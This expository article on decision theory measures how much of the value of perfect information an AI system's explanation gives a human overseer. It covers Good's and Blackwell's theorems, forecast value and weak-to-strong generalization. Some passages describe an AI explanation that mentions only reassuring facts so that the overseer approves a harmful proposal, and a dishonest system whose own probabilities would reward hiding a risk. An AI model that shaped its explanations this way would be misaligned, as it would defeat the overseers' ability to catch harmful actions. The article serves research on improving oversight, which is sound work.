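# Measuring an explanation by the share of the value of perfect information it recovers

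## Decisions under uncertainty and the value of information

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a person can expect to do by learning something before making a choice. Analysts use it to judge whether a clinical study, a survey or an expert's opinion is worth its price. It also gives a way to grade the explanations that AI systems offer for what they propose to do. An explanation is useful to the extent that it helps its reader make a better decision. Its score, called the recovered share, is that improvement divided by the improvement that full information would bring.

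### The overseer's problem

Suppose an AI system proposes an action and a person, the overseer, must decide whether to allow it. The overseer has less information than the system or less ability to use it. For example, the system may have read thousands of files before making a proposal that the overseer has two minutes to review. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes amplified oversight, a line of research that uses AI to help people supervise AI systems more capable than they are. It aims for feedback as good as a human could give if they understood, among other things, all of the system's reasons for an output. Overseers are seldom in that position, so in practice we need to know how close a given explanation brings them to it.

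Programmers who work with AI agents face a small version of the problem many times a day. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so approving nearly all of them can be reasonable. Whether it is a good policy depends on how often a request is dangerous, how much damage a dangerous one does, and how much is lost by rejecting a good one.

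### States, actions and payoffs

A decision problem is a formal description of such a choice. Hullman, Kale and Hartline's *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024), a paper on the design of decision studies, builds it from a state of the world that is uncertain at the time of the choice, a set of possible actions, and a rule that gives each action a score in each state. The score is the payoff. The probabilities of the states before any further evidence comes in form the prior. The expected payoff of an action is the average of its payoffs, with the probability of each state as the weight:

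E[u(a, s)] = Σ p(s) · u(a, s), summed over the states s

Here a is the action, s is the state, p(s) is the prior probability of that state, and u(a, s) is the payoff. The action can be a yes-or-no choice, but in some experiments it is a reported probability, which a scoring rule compares with the actual outcome.

An overseer can approve or reject a proposal that is safe with probability 0.8 and harmful with probability 0.2. For now, we assume the overseer knows the payoffs, though someone unsure of their own values would not.

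| | Safe (0.8) | Harmful (0.2) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | +10 | −50 | −2 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Approving blindly is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2, so an overseer who knows only the prior should reject, even though four in five such proposals are safe. The expected gain and expected loss are equal when the probability of harm is one in six, and approval is the better choice below that.

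### Perfect information

Suppose now that the overseer could learn, before deciding, whether the proposal is safe. They would approve if it is and reject if it is not, for an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the difference between this figure and the best that the overseer could do without knowing:

EVPI = E[maxₐ u(a, s)] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)] = 8 − 0 = 8

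Both terms contain an average and a maximum, in opposite order. In the first term, the overseer sees the state and then picks the best action for it. In the second, they pick one action without seeing the state and receive its average value over all the states.

Jackson (2024), in *voi for Value of Information calculation*, a guide to a software package for these calculations, gives another interpretation of EVPI as the average opportunity loss, which is the payoff of the action one should have taken minus the payoff of the action one took. An overseer who rejects everything loses nothing on harmful proposals and forgoes 10 on every safe one, for an average loss of 8. In this example, all the value of perfect information comes from approving safe proposals that the overseer would otherwise have rejected. An overseer who habitually approves everything would gain 10 from the same information,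 because their average payoff starts at −2. EVPI excludes the extra 2 because it is measured from the best uninformed choice, whatever a particular person does.

Both quantities appear in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models why a machine might submit to human control. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to allow or stop it. Its goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain how good the plan is. The human knows how good the plan is and stops it only if it is bad. With the payoffs above, waiting beats switching off by 8 and beats acting at once by 10. The robot's incentive to wait is the smaller of these differences, 8, which is the EVPI.

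The EVPI also depends on how close the two actions are in expected value. With the same payoffs, it peaks at about 8.3 when the probability of harm is one in six, at which point the overseer has no reason to prefer either action. At one in a hundred it is only 0.5, because blind approval is nearly always right.

### Imperfect information

Overseers rarely get to see the state itself. They see a signal, which is anything whose content is correlated with the state: a test result, a warning, an explanation. An ideal decider revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, and then takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the average gain from doing so:

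EVSI = E[maxₐ E[u(a, s) | v]] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

Here v is the signal, and the outer average in the first term is over all its possible values. The name comes from statistics, where the signal is a sample of data, but the formula works for any signal.

Suppose an automated check passes 90% of safe proposals and 10% of harmful ones. Out of every hundred proposals, 72 safe ones and 2 harmful ones pass. A proposal that passes therefore has less than a 3% chance of being harmful, while one that fails is more likely harmful than safe, so the overseer should approve those that pass and reject those that fail. The average payoff is 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 50 = 6.2, so the check is worth 6.2 out of a possible 8.

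Information has value in this framework only if it can change what someone does. A weaker check might pass 60% of safe proposals and 50% of harmful ones. A pass is still evidence, because it lowers the probability of harm from 20% to about 17%. But 17% is above one in six, so the ideal decider rejects the proposal whatever the result, and the check has no value.

Jackson works through a medical example that shows a different limit. A doctor chooses between a treatment with no costs or effects and a new one whose benefit is its effects minus its costs, both uncertain. The new treatment is better by 1 unit on average, and perfect information would add about 0.48. A study that measures the effects is worth 0.074 with 10 observations, 0.081 with 100 and 0.082 with 1,000. The value levels off because knowing the effects exactly is worth only 0.082, whereas knowing the costs exactly would be worth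 0.39. An explanation can be limited in the same way. If it covers one unknown in depth but leaves out the one that matters most to the decision, more detail about the first adds almost nothing.

These methods date from the 1960s. Raiffa and Schlaifer wrote *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, first published in 1961, to make the theory of utility and subjective probability usable for practical questions about sampling, such as how much data is worth paying for. In "Information Value Theory" (1966), Ronald Howard asked what a construction company should pay to learn the lowest rival bid before submitting its own. He imagined a clairvoyant who reveals an unknown quantity exactly, and some analysts still call the value of perfect information the value of clairvoyance.

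### Good's theorem

For an ideal decider, neither EVPI nor EVSI can be negative. The usual reference for this result is a three-page 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good. Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both are correct relative to the evidence behind them. Good answered that the larger body of evidence leads to decisions with at least as high an expected payoff, provided that consulting it does not itself reduce the payoff. Frank Ramsey had proved a version in an unpublished manuscript in the 1920s, the logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related result in 1931, and L. J. Savage included a proof in a 1954 book.

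The proof compares two ways of choosing entries from a table with a row for each action and a column for each possible result of the observation. Each entry is the sum, over the states, of the action's payoff in that state multiplied by the probability that the state and the result occur together. For the stronger of the two checks above, the entries for "approve" are +6.2 when the check passes and −8.2 when it fails, and both entries for "reject" are 0. Someone who decides without the check must choose a single row, which totals −2 for approving or 0 for rejecting. Someone who decides after seeing the result can choose the better entry in each column, for a total of 6.2. This total can never be lower than the best row total, because the informed decider can always pick the same row in every column. The two are equal only if a single action is best whatever the result, as with the weaker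 check.

The theorem is about expectations, so a free observation may still mislead in a given case. For example, two harmful proposals in every hundred pass the stronger check, and the overseer loses 50 on each. The observation must also be free, which Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, take to exclude every cost, including time and lost opportunities.

Other conditions are easier to overlook. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that the observation must leave the state unchanged, and gives the example of a film scene in which Costello, who is supposed to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it works. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee can also fail in strategic settings, where the decider's actions change the probabilities of the states. An overseer may be in such a setting if the AI system adapts its proposals to what was approved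 before.

Ahmed and Salow argue that even someone who reasons correctly can lose by looking at evidence. Their example is an unmarked clock with one hand and 60 possible positions, which an observer can read only to within one step either way. If the hand is at 53, an observer who glances at it can't rule out 52, 53 or 54, and two of those three are even. Wherever the hand is, the observer will think the wrong answer more likely when asked whether the number is odd or even. If the observer can pay 60 cents to bet on either answer, and a correct bet returns a dollar, they would do better not to look. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether this is the right account of what a glance reveals.

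### Why the theorem does not protect real people

For human oversight, the most important condition concerns the decider. The proof assumes, as Skyrms makes explicit, that the person will update by Bayes' rule on what they learn and then choose the best action, and that they know this in advance. Skyrms's counterexample is a "compulsive loser" who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst action available. Ahmed and Salow cite 1989 work by Geanakoplos that traces failures of the theorem to even ordinary lapses, such as taking a signal at face value, forgetting, and wishful thinking.

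Suppose the AI system attaches a fluent justification to every proposal, safe or harmful. The justification is not evidence, so an ideal decider would still reject every proposal and average 0. An overseer who finds it reassuring approves everything and averages −2. An overseer can also do worse with real evidence, since approving whatever passes the weaker check averages −0.2, slightly worse than with no check.

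An overseer with perfect information can also lose much of its value by acting on it unreliably. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who knows exactly what a plan is worth but errs at random, more often when less is at stake. The human approves a plan with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the plan's payoff and β is the amount of noise. With β at 50, an overseer in the running example would approve 55% of safe proposals and 27% of harmful ones. The average payoff would be about 1.7, compared with the 8 that the same knowledge is worth to an ideal decider. As the noise increases, the choice approaches a coin toss and the average payoff approaches −1.

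Experiments have found that people can give AI too little or too much weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a 2023 study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz in which AI predictions did not improve the performance of professional radiologists on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and overlooked how much the AI's evidence overlapped with their own. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that people checking the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences relied too heavily on AI when shown its explanation, confidence and verdict, but not when shown only search results and quoted evidence.

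Anthropic tested the simplest case, in which the decisive information was already on the screen. Partway through a coding session, 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission request for a clearly dangerous command, and 143 (13.6%) refused it. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user would, but low stakes alone do not easily explain why the refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. Reading a request takes attention, which is a cost in Ahmed and Salow's sense, and few testers seem to have been reading closely by the fiftieth request.

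## How the recovered share is defined and what its values mean

The recovered share compares three decision values for the same overseer and the same kind of proposal. A decision value is the expected payoff of the decisions a person actually makes, given how often each state really occurs. V_before is the overseer's decision value without the explanation, and V_after is the value with it. V_full is the decision value of someone who has full information and uses it perfectly.

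recovered share = (V_after − V_before) / (V_full − V_before)

A share of 0 means the explanation left the overseer's decisions no better on average, and a share of 1 means the overseer now does as well as anyone could with full information. A share in between, such as one half, means the overseer earns the same average payoff as someone who gets full information about a random half of the proposals and decides about the rest as before.

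### A worked example

In the earlier example, 80% of proposals are safe (+10 if approved) and 20% are harmful (−50 if approved). Suppose the AI system explains each proposal, and each explanation reads either "clear" or "flagged". Like the stronger automated check, the explanations clear 90% of safe proposals and 10% of harmful ones. An ideal reader therefore approves every clear proposal, rejects the rest, and again averages 6.2 per proposal.

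A real overseer is less consistent. Suppose they approve 80% of clear proposals and 10% of flagged ones. They then approve 73% of safe proposals (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 17% of harmful ones (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1), which gives

V_after = 0.8 × 0.73 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.17 × 50 = 5.84 − 1.70 = 4.14

If this overseer used to reject everything, which is the best policy without evidence, V_before is 0. V_full, the average payoff with perfect information, is 8, so the share is 4.14 / 8, or 52%.

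The share can differ sharply from accuracy. This overseer makes the right decision on 75% of proposals. If a soothing explanation persuades another overseer to approve everything, that overseer is right on 80% but averages −2, a share of −2 / 8, or −25%. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but here one wrong approval lowers the average as much as five wrong rejections.

### Scoring decisions by the facts

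If we calculated V_after from the overseer's beliefs after reading, an explanation could get a high share just by being persuasive. Suppose the soothing explanation convinces the overseer that every proposal is 99% likely to be safe. The overseer would then value each approval at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4, a share of 118%. But 20% of the proposals are still harmful, so each approval actually loses 2 on average.

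*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) dealt with this problem at NASA's Mission Control Center, where flight engineers monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems. If something looked wrong while an engine was firing, an engineer had to decide quickly whether to continue, stop, or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing with a faulty engine could destroy the Shuttle, while stopping too early could force it to ditch in the ocean. The monitoring software had all the sensor readings and a probabilistic model of the engines, and it had to choose how much to display.

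Their expected value of revealed information (EVRI) is for an expert who reasons as well as the model does, but only from the readings on display:

EVRI = Σ p(s | all) · u(a*(E + e), s) − Σ p(s | all) · u(a*(E), s), summed over the states s

Here E is the data already on the screen, e is the proposed addition, and "all" is all the evidence available to the computer. The action a*(E) is the one that looks best to someone who sees only E. The viewer chooses on partial evidence, but the formula scores the choices made with and without e using probabilities based on all the evidence. If adding e does not change the action, the EVRI is zero.

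This matters even when an explanation contains nothing false. Suppose the probability of harm from one proposal is 40% given everything the system knows, but the explanation mentions only the reassuring parts, and given those alone it would be 5%. An overseer who relies on the explanation alone switches from rejecting to approving and expects to gain 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7. The EVRI uses the 40% probability, so it is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14.

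Novices may not choose the best action even for the data they see. For them, Horvitz and Barry defined the expected value of displayed information (EVDI), which replaces the single best action with the probability that the person takes each action:

EVDI = Σₐ p(a | E + e) Σₛ p(s | all) · u(a, s, t(E + e)) − Σₐ p(a | E) Σₛ p(s | all) · u(a, s, t(E))

Here, t is the time the person needs to review what is on the screen. An addition can have a negative value even if it leads to a better choice, because the choice may come too late. To predict what novices would do, Horvitz and Barry asked experienced trainers to remove from the full engine model the distinctions that trainees tend to miss. They considered EVRI better for live missions, where only experts made the decisions, and EVDI promising for training.

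The numerator of the recovered share, V_after − V_before, is the average EVDI over many occasions, provided the payoffs include the cost of reading time. It is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. Horvitz and Barry used models they had built with propulsion experts, and were still looking for ways to allow for the models' errors and gaps. In an experiment, the researcher often knows the true state of every case and can count outcomes instead of relying on a model's probabilities. The difficulty is greatest when the AI system is the best-informed party, because if it is wrong or dishonest about a risk, its own probabilities will also give a high score to the explanation that hid the risk.

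### Perfect information or the best use of the evidence

Full information could mean knowing the true state or making ideal use of all existing evidence. Evidence often leaves the state uncertain, so the choice between these definitions can change the share a great deal.

*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone deciding whether to salt a parking lot before a cold night. The person loses 10 points for salting if it does not freeze, 100 points for not salting if it does, and nothing otherwise. The expected low is always 5°C, but the forecast's standard deviation is 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees with equal probability. The chance of freezing is therefore 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%, with an average of 7.96%.

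Without a forecast chart, the best policy is never to salt, which averages −7.96 points. A chart that shows only the expected low looks the same every night, so it adds nothing. If the chart also shows the uncertainty, an ideal reader can salt on the two least certain kinds of night and raise the average to −5.69. This gain of 2.27 is the value of available information. Someone who knew whether it would freeze would never lose a point, so the EVPI is 7.96, and the best chart recovers 29% of it.

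A person who reads that chart perfectly therefore recovers 100% of the value of available information but 29% of the EVPI. Because the weather is uncertain, redesigning the chart would not recover any of the remaining 71%. It is best to report both shares, since dividing only by the EVPI makes a perfect explanation of weak evidence look bad, and dividing only by the value of available information can hide the 5.69 points a night that even the ideal reader loses.

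The available evidence includes everything the overseer could consult, and the explanation often only summarizes it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that if a system computes its explanation from its own prediction and a case file, an ideal decider who already has both gains nothing from the explanation. People can still gain, because the explanation may show them something in the file they would have missed. Guo and colleagues therefore set the ceiling at ideal use of the whole file, which may be well above ideal use of the explanation alone.

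In the running example, suppose the explanation conveys everything in the evidence that bears on safety. The available information is then worth 6.2, and the real overseer recovers 4.14 of that, or 67%, compared with 52% of the value of perfect information.

### The starting point, and shares below 0 or above 1

The overseer in the example started from the best uninformed policy, but real overseers often do not. Suppose this one used to approve a quarter of all proposals at random, for an average of −0.5. The explanation raises that average by 4.64, and perfect information would raise it by 8.5, so the share is 55%. Dividing 4.64 by the EVPI of 8 gives 58%, because the EVPI measures the gain from a starting average of 0.

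The mismatch grows when the starting point is worse. An overseer who used to approve everything starts at −2. If they learn to follow the explanation perfectly, they gain 8.2, which is 82% of the 10 they could have gained but 102.5% of the EVPI. Guo and colleagues measure the ceiling from the rational baseline, which is the expected payoff of an ideal decider who knows only the prior. They point out that people's improvement can exceed the ceiling in this way, and they consider this a sign of poor task design, because simply telling participants the prior might have improved their decisions.

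In the example, a manager could tell the overseer that blind approval loses 2 on average. If the overseer then rejected everything, they would gain 2 out of a possible 10, a share of 20%, without learning anything about any particular proposal. For someone deciding whether to introduce the explanation, correcting a bad habit is a benefit and should count toward the share. But it should not count when measuring how much the overseer learned about individual cases, so the rational baseline is then the better starting point.

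The share can't exceed 1 when the ceiling is perfect information and the numerator and denominator both use the overseer's own starting point, because nobody can do better than always picking the best action. If the ceiling is instead the available evidence, an overseer who knows something the researcher left out can score above 1. For example, a doctor may notice something about a patient that isn't in the file. Guo and colleagues suggest testing for such knowledge by checking whether an ideal decision-maker who already has the file would gain from also seeing what people decided.

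A negative share means that the overseer would do better without the explanation. The share can fall below −100%. An explanation that led the overseer to approve every harmful proposal and reject every safe one would lower their average to −10, a share of −125% if they started at 0. If each harmful approval caused a loss of 500, the share would be −1,250%.

### How payoffs and options change the share

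The share depends on the explanation, the reader and the decision problem. Suppose the overseer always responds to the explanation in the same way, and only the loss from approving a harmful proposal changes. For each size of loss, V_before is the value of the best uninformed policy.

| Loss from a harmful approval | EVPI | Share for an ideal reader | Share for the real overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
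| 10 | 2 | 50% | −25% |
| 40 | 8 | 80% | 56% |
| 50 | 8 | 78% | 52% |
| 200 | 8 | 40% | −12% |
| 500 | 8 | 0% | −140% |

When the loss from a harmful approval is only 10, blind approval is a good policy, and the real overseer does worse than that by rejecting about a quarter of the safe proposals. When the loss is 500, the overseer should reject anything with more than a 2% chance of harm. A proposal that reads "clear" still has a 2.7% chance, so the explanation is useless to an ideal reader and leads to large losses for someone who keeps acting on it. Both shares peak at a loss of 40, where blind approval and blind rejection are equally good.

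Weather forecasters have studied this dependence in detail. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, considers a user who can pay a cost C to protect against bad weather or risk a loss L. The value of a forecast to that user is

V = (E_C − E_F) / (E_C − E_P)

where E_C is the user's average expense under the best policy that relies only on how often the weather event occurs, E_F is the expense when acting on the forecast, and E_P is the expense with a perfect forecast. V depends on the payoffs only through the ratio C/L, which is also the probability above which protection is worth paying for. In the overseer's problem, where rejecting is the protective action, it is one in six.

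Richardson calculated V for five-day forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain or snow in 24 hours, across the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. Users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 could get up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, while those with a ratio above 0.6 or below 0.2 got nothing. V is always highest for users whose cost-loss ratio equals the frequency of the event, which is why the table peaks at 40.

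These were yes-or-no forecasts. Probability forecasts were worth more to every user and helped a much wider range of them, because each user could choose their own threshold for acting. The same should be true of explanations. A verdict of "clear" depends on one view of how much risk is acceptable, and an overseer with more at stake can't recover the finer information behind it.

The recovered share also depends on the available actions. Suppose the overseer can also send a proposal to an expert who always decides correctly, at a cost of 2. Sending everything to the expert averages 6, so perfect information would add only 2. An ideal reader of the explanation would approve the clear proposals and send the flagged ones to the expert, for an average of 6.48. The explanation now recovers 0.48 / 2, or 24%, down from 78%, because the overseer needs it less, even though it is just as informative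 as before.

### Units, stakes and averages

Changing the units of payoff does not change the share. If we multiply every payoff by the same positive number, the number cancels out of the fraction, and if we add the same amount to every payoff, the amount cancels in the subtractions. The added amount can differ between safe and harmful proposals, as long as it is the same for every action.

The subtractions keep pay that could be earned without the chart from counting as recovered value. Wu and colleagues imagine paying each participant in the salting task a dollar per decision, minus one cent for every point lost. An ideal decider earns 92.0 cents on average without the chart and 94.3 cents with it. Ignoring the chart therefore earns almost 98% as much as using it, but recovers none of the chart's value. Perfect information would earn a full dollar, so the chart's share of the EVPI is still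 29%.

The disadvantage is that a share doesn't show how much is at stake. Multiplying it by the denominator gives the absolute value. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, do this for weather forecasts. If perfect forecasts would save the European economy €100 billion, forecasts with a value of 0.2 would save €20 billion.

The share becomes unstable when its denominator, the EVPI, is small. If only one proposal in a hundred is harmful, blind approval averages 9.4 and the EVPI is just 0.5. An explanation that made the overseer reject one proposal in twenty at random would lower the average by 0.47, which is 5% of the payoff but a share of −94%. In an experiment, a difference of that size could easily be noise. If the EVPI is zero, because one action is best in every state or the overseer already decides perfectly, the share is undefined.

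Small denominators also distort averages. Suppose an overseer handles equal numbers of routine and risky proposals. Explanations recover all of the 0.5 available on each routine proposal, but only 0.8 of the 8 available on each risky one. The mean of the two shares, 100% and 10%, is 55%, but the explanations recovered only 1.3 of the 8.5 available on each pair of proposals, or about 15%. It is better to divide the total gain by the total possible gain. For a single proposal, the share may be undefined. An overseer who rejected everything before receiving explanations has nothing to gain on a harmful proposal, so the denominator is zero.

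Forecasters combine users in a similar way. According to Richardson, the Brier skill score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts, equals the overall value of the forecasts to a group of users spread evenly over all cost-loss ratios. This overall value is the group's total saving divided by the total saving possible. Palmer and Richardson describe it as an average of V over all users, which is correct only if each user's V is weighted by what that user could have saved.

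Even a properly calculated total depends on who is in the group. For forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain or snow in a day, the overall value was 0.06, but the users who benefited most got about 0.6. Nearly all the value went to people with low cost-loss ratios, and the few published estimates suggest that many real users have such ratios. Richardson cites 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards. An average share for AI explanations would likewise need to be calculated over a realistic mix of decisions.

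### Related ratios

Decision analysis textbooks define the efficiency of sample information as EVSI divided by EVPI. For the explanation in the example, it is 6.2 / 8, or 78%. This is the share an ideal reader would recover, so it measures the signal's value regardless of how the actual reader uses it.

The forecasters' ratio also assumes that users act sensibly on what they are told. It is still used for AI weather models, where it is called relative economic value. *GenCast* (2023) defines it as the expense a forecast saves relative to what a perfect forecast would save. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on six-hour forecasts of extreme rain, reports the value for a user who acts at the best probability threshold, so a real user who chose a worse threshold would get less.

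Wu and colleagues' ratio measures what people do. Its numerator is the participants' average score minus the rational baseline, and its denominator is the value of available information. In the example it is 4.14 / 6.2, or 67%, whatever the overseer did before. They prefer the rational baseline to random guessing because participants can often beat random guessing without looking at the chart. Only a score above the rational baseline shows that people got useful information from it. Wu and colleagues set negative values to 0, so their ratio can't distinguish an explanation that people ignored from one that made their decisions worse. The recovered share keeps negative values because an overseer needs to know when an explanation does harm.

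A ratio of the same form has been common in AI safety research since Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how well a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. As a stand-in for human supervisors, they used small language models to label data for larger ones. They measured the result by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

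"Weak" is the small model's performance, "weak-to-strong" is the large model's performance after training on the small model's labels, and "strong ceiling" is the large model's performance after training on correct labels. GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged confidence in its own predictions. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same formula.

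PGR measures how well the strong party performs after learning from the weak one, whereas the recovered share measures how well the weak party decides after hearing from the strong one. PGR's ceiling is what the strong model can do, not a perfect score, so it is more like available information than perfect information. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), the strong models correctly answered only 7% to 13% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, even after training on correct labels, so a PGR of 1 on that task would still mean getting most of the questions wrong.

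The denominator has caused problems for PGR too. In some of that paper's comparisons, the weak model outperformed the strong ceiling, which made the denominator negative, and the paper treats PGR as invalid in such cases. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found that differences in PGR between weak models gave no meaningful insight, and mostly reported plain accuracy instead. Reporting V_before, V_after and V_full alongside a recovered share can avoid much of this difficulty, because readers can then see how large the gap was.

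## Where value is lost between the facts and the decision

Guo and colleagues show that an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation of evidence they already have. Such an explanation can therefore help real people only by making up for some way in which they fall short of the ideal, so the result is a useful starting point for finding where value is lost.

### Garbling and Blackwell's theorem

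The proof of this result relies on the statistician David Blackwell's 1951 theorem about when one signal is better than another for every purpose. A signal W is a garbling of a signal V if someone who sees only V could produce W from it, randomizing if necessary.

In the running example, the weaker check passes 60% of safe proposals and 50% of harmful ones, while the stronger check passes 90% and 10%. The weaker check is a garbling of the stronger one, because we can reproduce its pass rates by reporting "pass" 61.25% of the time when the stronger check passes a proposal and 48.75% of the time when it fails one. Safe proposals then pass 0.9 × 61.25% + 0.1 × 48.75% = 60% of the time, and harmful ones pass 0.1 × 61.25% + 0.9 × 48.75% = 50% of the time.

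Blackwell proved that an ideal decider does at least as well with V as with W in every decision problem if, and only if, W is a garbling of V. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) describes garbling as adding noise to the original signal, which can lower the expected payoff or leave it unchanged but never raise it. The "if" part holds because a decider who has V can produce W from it and then do whatever they would have done with W. The "only if" part, which is harder to prove, means that if W is not a garbling of V, then W is the better signal in at least one decision problem.

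The theorem leaves many pairs of signals unranked. For example, a strict check might pass only half of the safe proposals but none of the harmful ones. Neither this check nor the stronger one is a garbling of the other, so which is better depends on the payoffs. If approving a harmful proposal loses 50, the stronger check is worth 6.2 and the strict check is worth 4. If it loses 500, the strict check is still worth 4, but the stronger check is worth nothing.

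### Why the explanation is redundant

Guo and colleagues compare two ideal deciders. One has the case file x and the AI's prediction ŷ, and the other also has the explanation z. The proof shows that each decider's evidence is a garbling of the other's.

In one direction, the AI system computes z from x and ŷ by a fixed rule, so for any state s

p(x, ŷ, z | s) = p(z | x, ŷ) · p(x, ŷ | s)

Here p(z | x, ŷ) is 1 for the explanation that the rule produces and 0 for every other explanation. It does not depend on s, so a decider who has only the file and the prediction could generate the explanation without knowing more about the state. A decider who also has the explanation can ignore it. By Blackwell's theorem, the two can therefore do equally well in every decision problem.

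By the same reasoning, the prediction adds nothing for an ideal decider who already has all the model's inputs. The same is true of explanations with a random element, such as text sampled from a language model, provided the randomness is unrelated to the state.

### What the proof assumes

The result holds only if the decider has all the information the system used. In the running example, the overseer started with only the prior, so "clear" and "flagged" were new information, worth 6.2 to an ideal reader. Similarly, an AI agent gives the overseer new facts when it truthfully reports what it found by running a test or searching a database the overseer can't access.

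The ideal decider must also know how the evidence relates to the state, such as how often files with a given feature turn out to be harmful. Guo and colleagues assume this decider knows all such frequencies. A model trained on millions of cases may have learned patterns that no overseer knows, and its prediction can then inform even someone who has read the whole file.

Finally, the decider must be able to reason without limit. Such a reasoner, knowing the axioms, would learn nothing more from a mathematical proof, but mathematicians do learn from proofs. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) discusses this as an apparent paradox, because in information theory a deterministic transformation of data can never increase information. The standard measures assume observers with unlimited computing capacity. The paper proposes another measure, epiplexity, for what an observer with limited capacity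 can learn from data, and argues that in this sense computation can create information.

### How explanations help limited reasoners

Guo and colleagues describe several kinds of limited decider, including the misinformed agent, who takes in only a garbled version of the file. For example, an overseer who skims the file in two minutes may end up with evidence no better than the weaker check, and their best policy is then to reject everything. If a thorough reading would be as informative as the stronger check, an explanation that reports the result of such a reading is worth 6.2 to this overseer, assuming the explanation is easier to use than the file. Guo and colleagues argue that anyone who offers such explanations implicitly makes this assumption.

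A misoptimizing agent knows the probabilities but chooses erratically, like the noisy human in the off-switch model. Such a person may do better by relying on the AI's recommendation, and an explanation can help them judge when to do so. In the earlier calculation, noise reduced the average payoff of an overseer with perfect information to about 1.7. If nine times in ten they followed a recommendation as accurate as the stronger check, and otherwise made their own noisy choice, they would average about 5.8.

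A person deciding how far to trust a recommendation might check whether the explanation highlights the features they would have looked at themselves. This check is only as good as the person's own understanding of the problem, and a wrong recommendation with plausible highlights would also pass it.

An uninformed agent does not know how the evidence or the AI's predictions relate to the state, so it has no basis for judging an explanation. The explanation can help this agent only if it contains direct information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

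An explanation can also be useful without containing any information about the case at hand. For example, a note that the system is often wrong about a certain type of file is the same for every such file, but it may prompt the overseer to read the file more carefully. Guo and colleagues use this to argue against the view that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the AI's answer.

### Three values of an explanation

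Because an explanation can work in these different ways, Guo and colleagues define three values for it:

- theoretic value = R_file − R_prior
- human-complementary value = R_file − R_decisions
- behavioral value = B_with − B_without

Each R is the expected payoff of an ideal decider who has only the evidence named in the subscript. For R_decisions, that evidence is what people decided without the explanation. Each B is the average payoff people actually achieve, with or without the explanation.

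Suppose an ideal reader of the file would average 7 in the running example. An overseer who has the file but no explanation approves 70% of safe proposals and 20% of harmful ones, and averages 3.6. An ideal decider who saw only these decisions could do no better than copy them. With the explanation, the overseer's average rises to 4.14. The theoretic value is therefore 7, the human-complementary value is 7 − 3.6 = 3.4, and the behavioral value is 4.14 − 3.6 = 0.54. The explanation has recovered 16% of the human-complementary value, or 8% of the theoretic value.

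The theoretic value is the most that any explanation of this file could add for someone who starts from the best uninformed policy, so it is the same whichever explanation is used. If it is small, there is little point in designing an explanation. If it is large but the human-complementary value is small, people's decisions already reflect most of what the file contains. Guo and colleagues recommend checking both values before testing an explanation on people.

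The human-complementary value can never exceed the theoretic value. The behavioral value can exceed both when people start from a bad policy, such as approving everything. An ideal decider who saw only approvals would learn nothing from them and reject everything, so it would start from a better policy and have less room to improve.

The theoretic value also divides into what the explanation conveys by itself and what remains in the file. If the explanation alone is worth 6.2 to an ideal reader, the remaining 0.8 is available only to someone who also uses the file. The explanation may help them find the right part of the file.

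### Three places where value is lost

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 8 for the original overseer, who rejected everything before receiving explanations. An ideal reader of the explanation would gain 6.2, so the explanation's omissions lose 1.8, or 22.5% of the EVPI. The overseer gains 4.14 on average, or 52%, and so loses another 2.06, or about 26%, by using the explanation less well than an ideal reader would.

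Wu and colleagues divide the overseer's part into belief loss and optimization loss. Belief loss occurs when people fail to tell apart cases that the explanation distinguishes. Optimization loss occurs when they notice the difference but do not respond to it in the best way. With the denominator of the recovered share, the formulas are:

- omission = (V_full − R_V) / (V_full − V_before)
- belief loss = (R_V − R_B) / (V_full − V_before)
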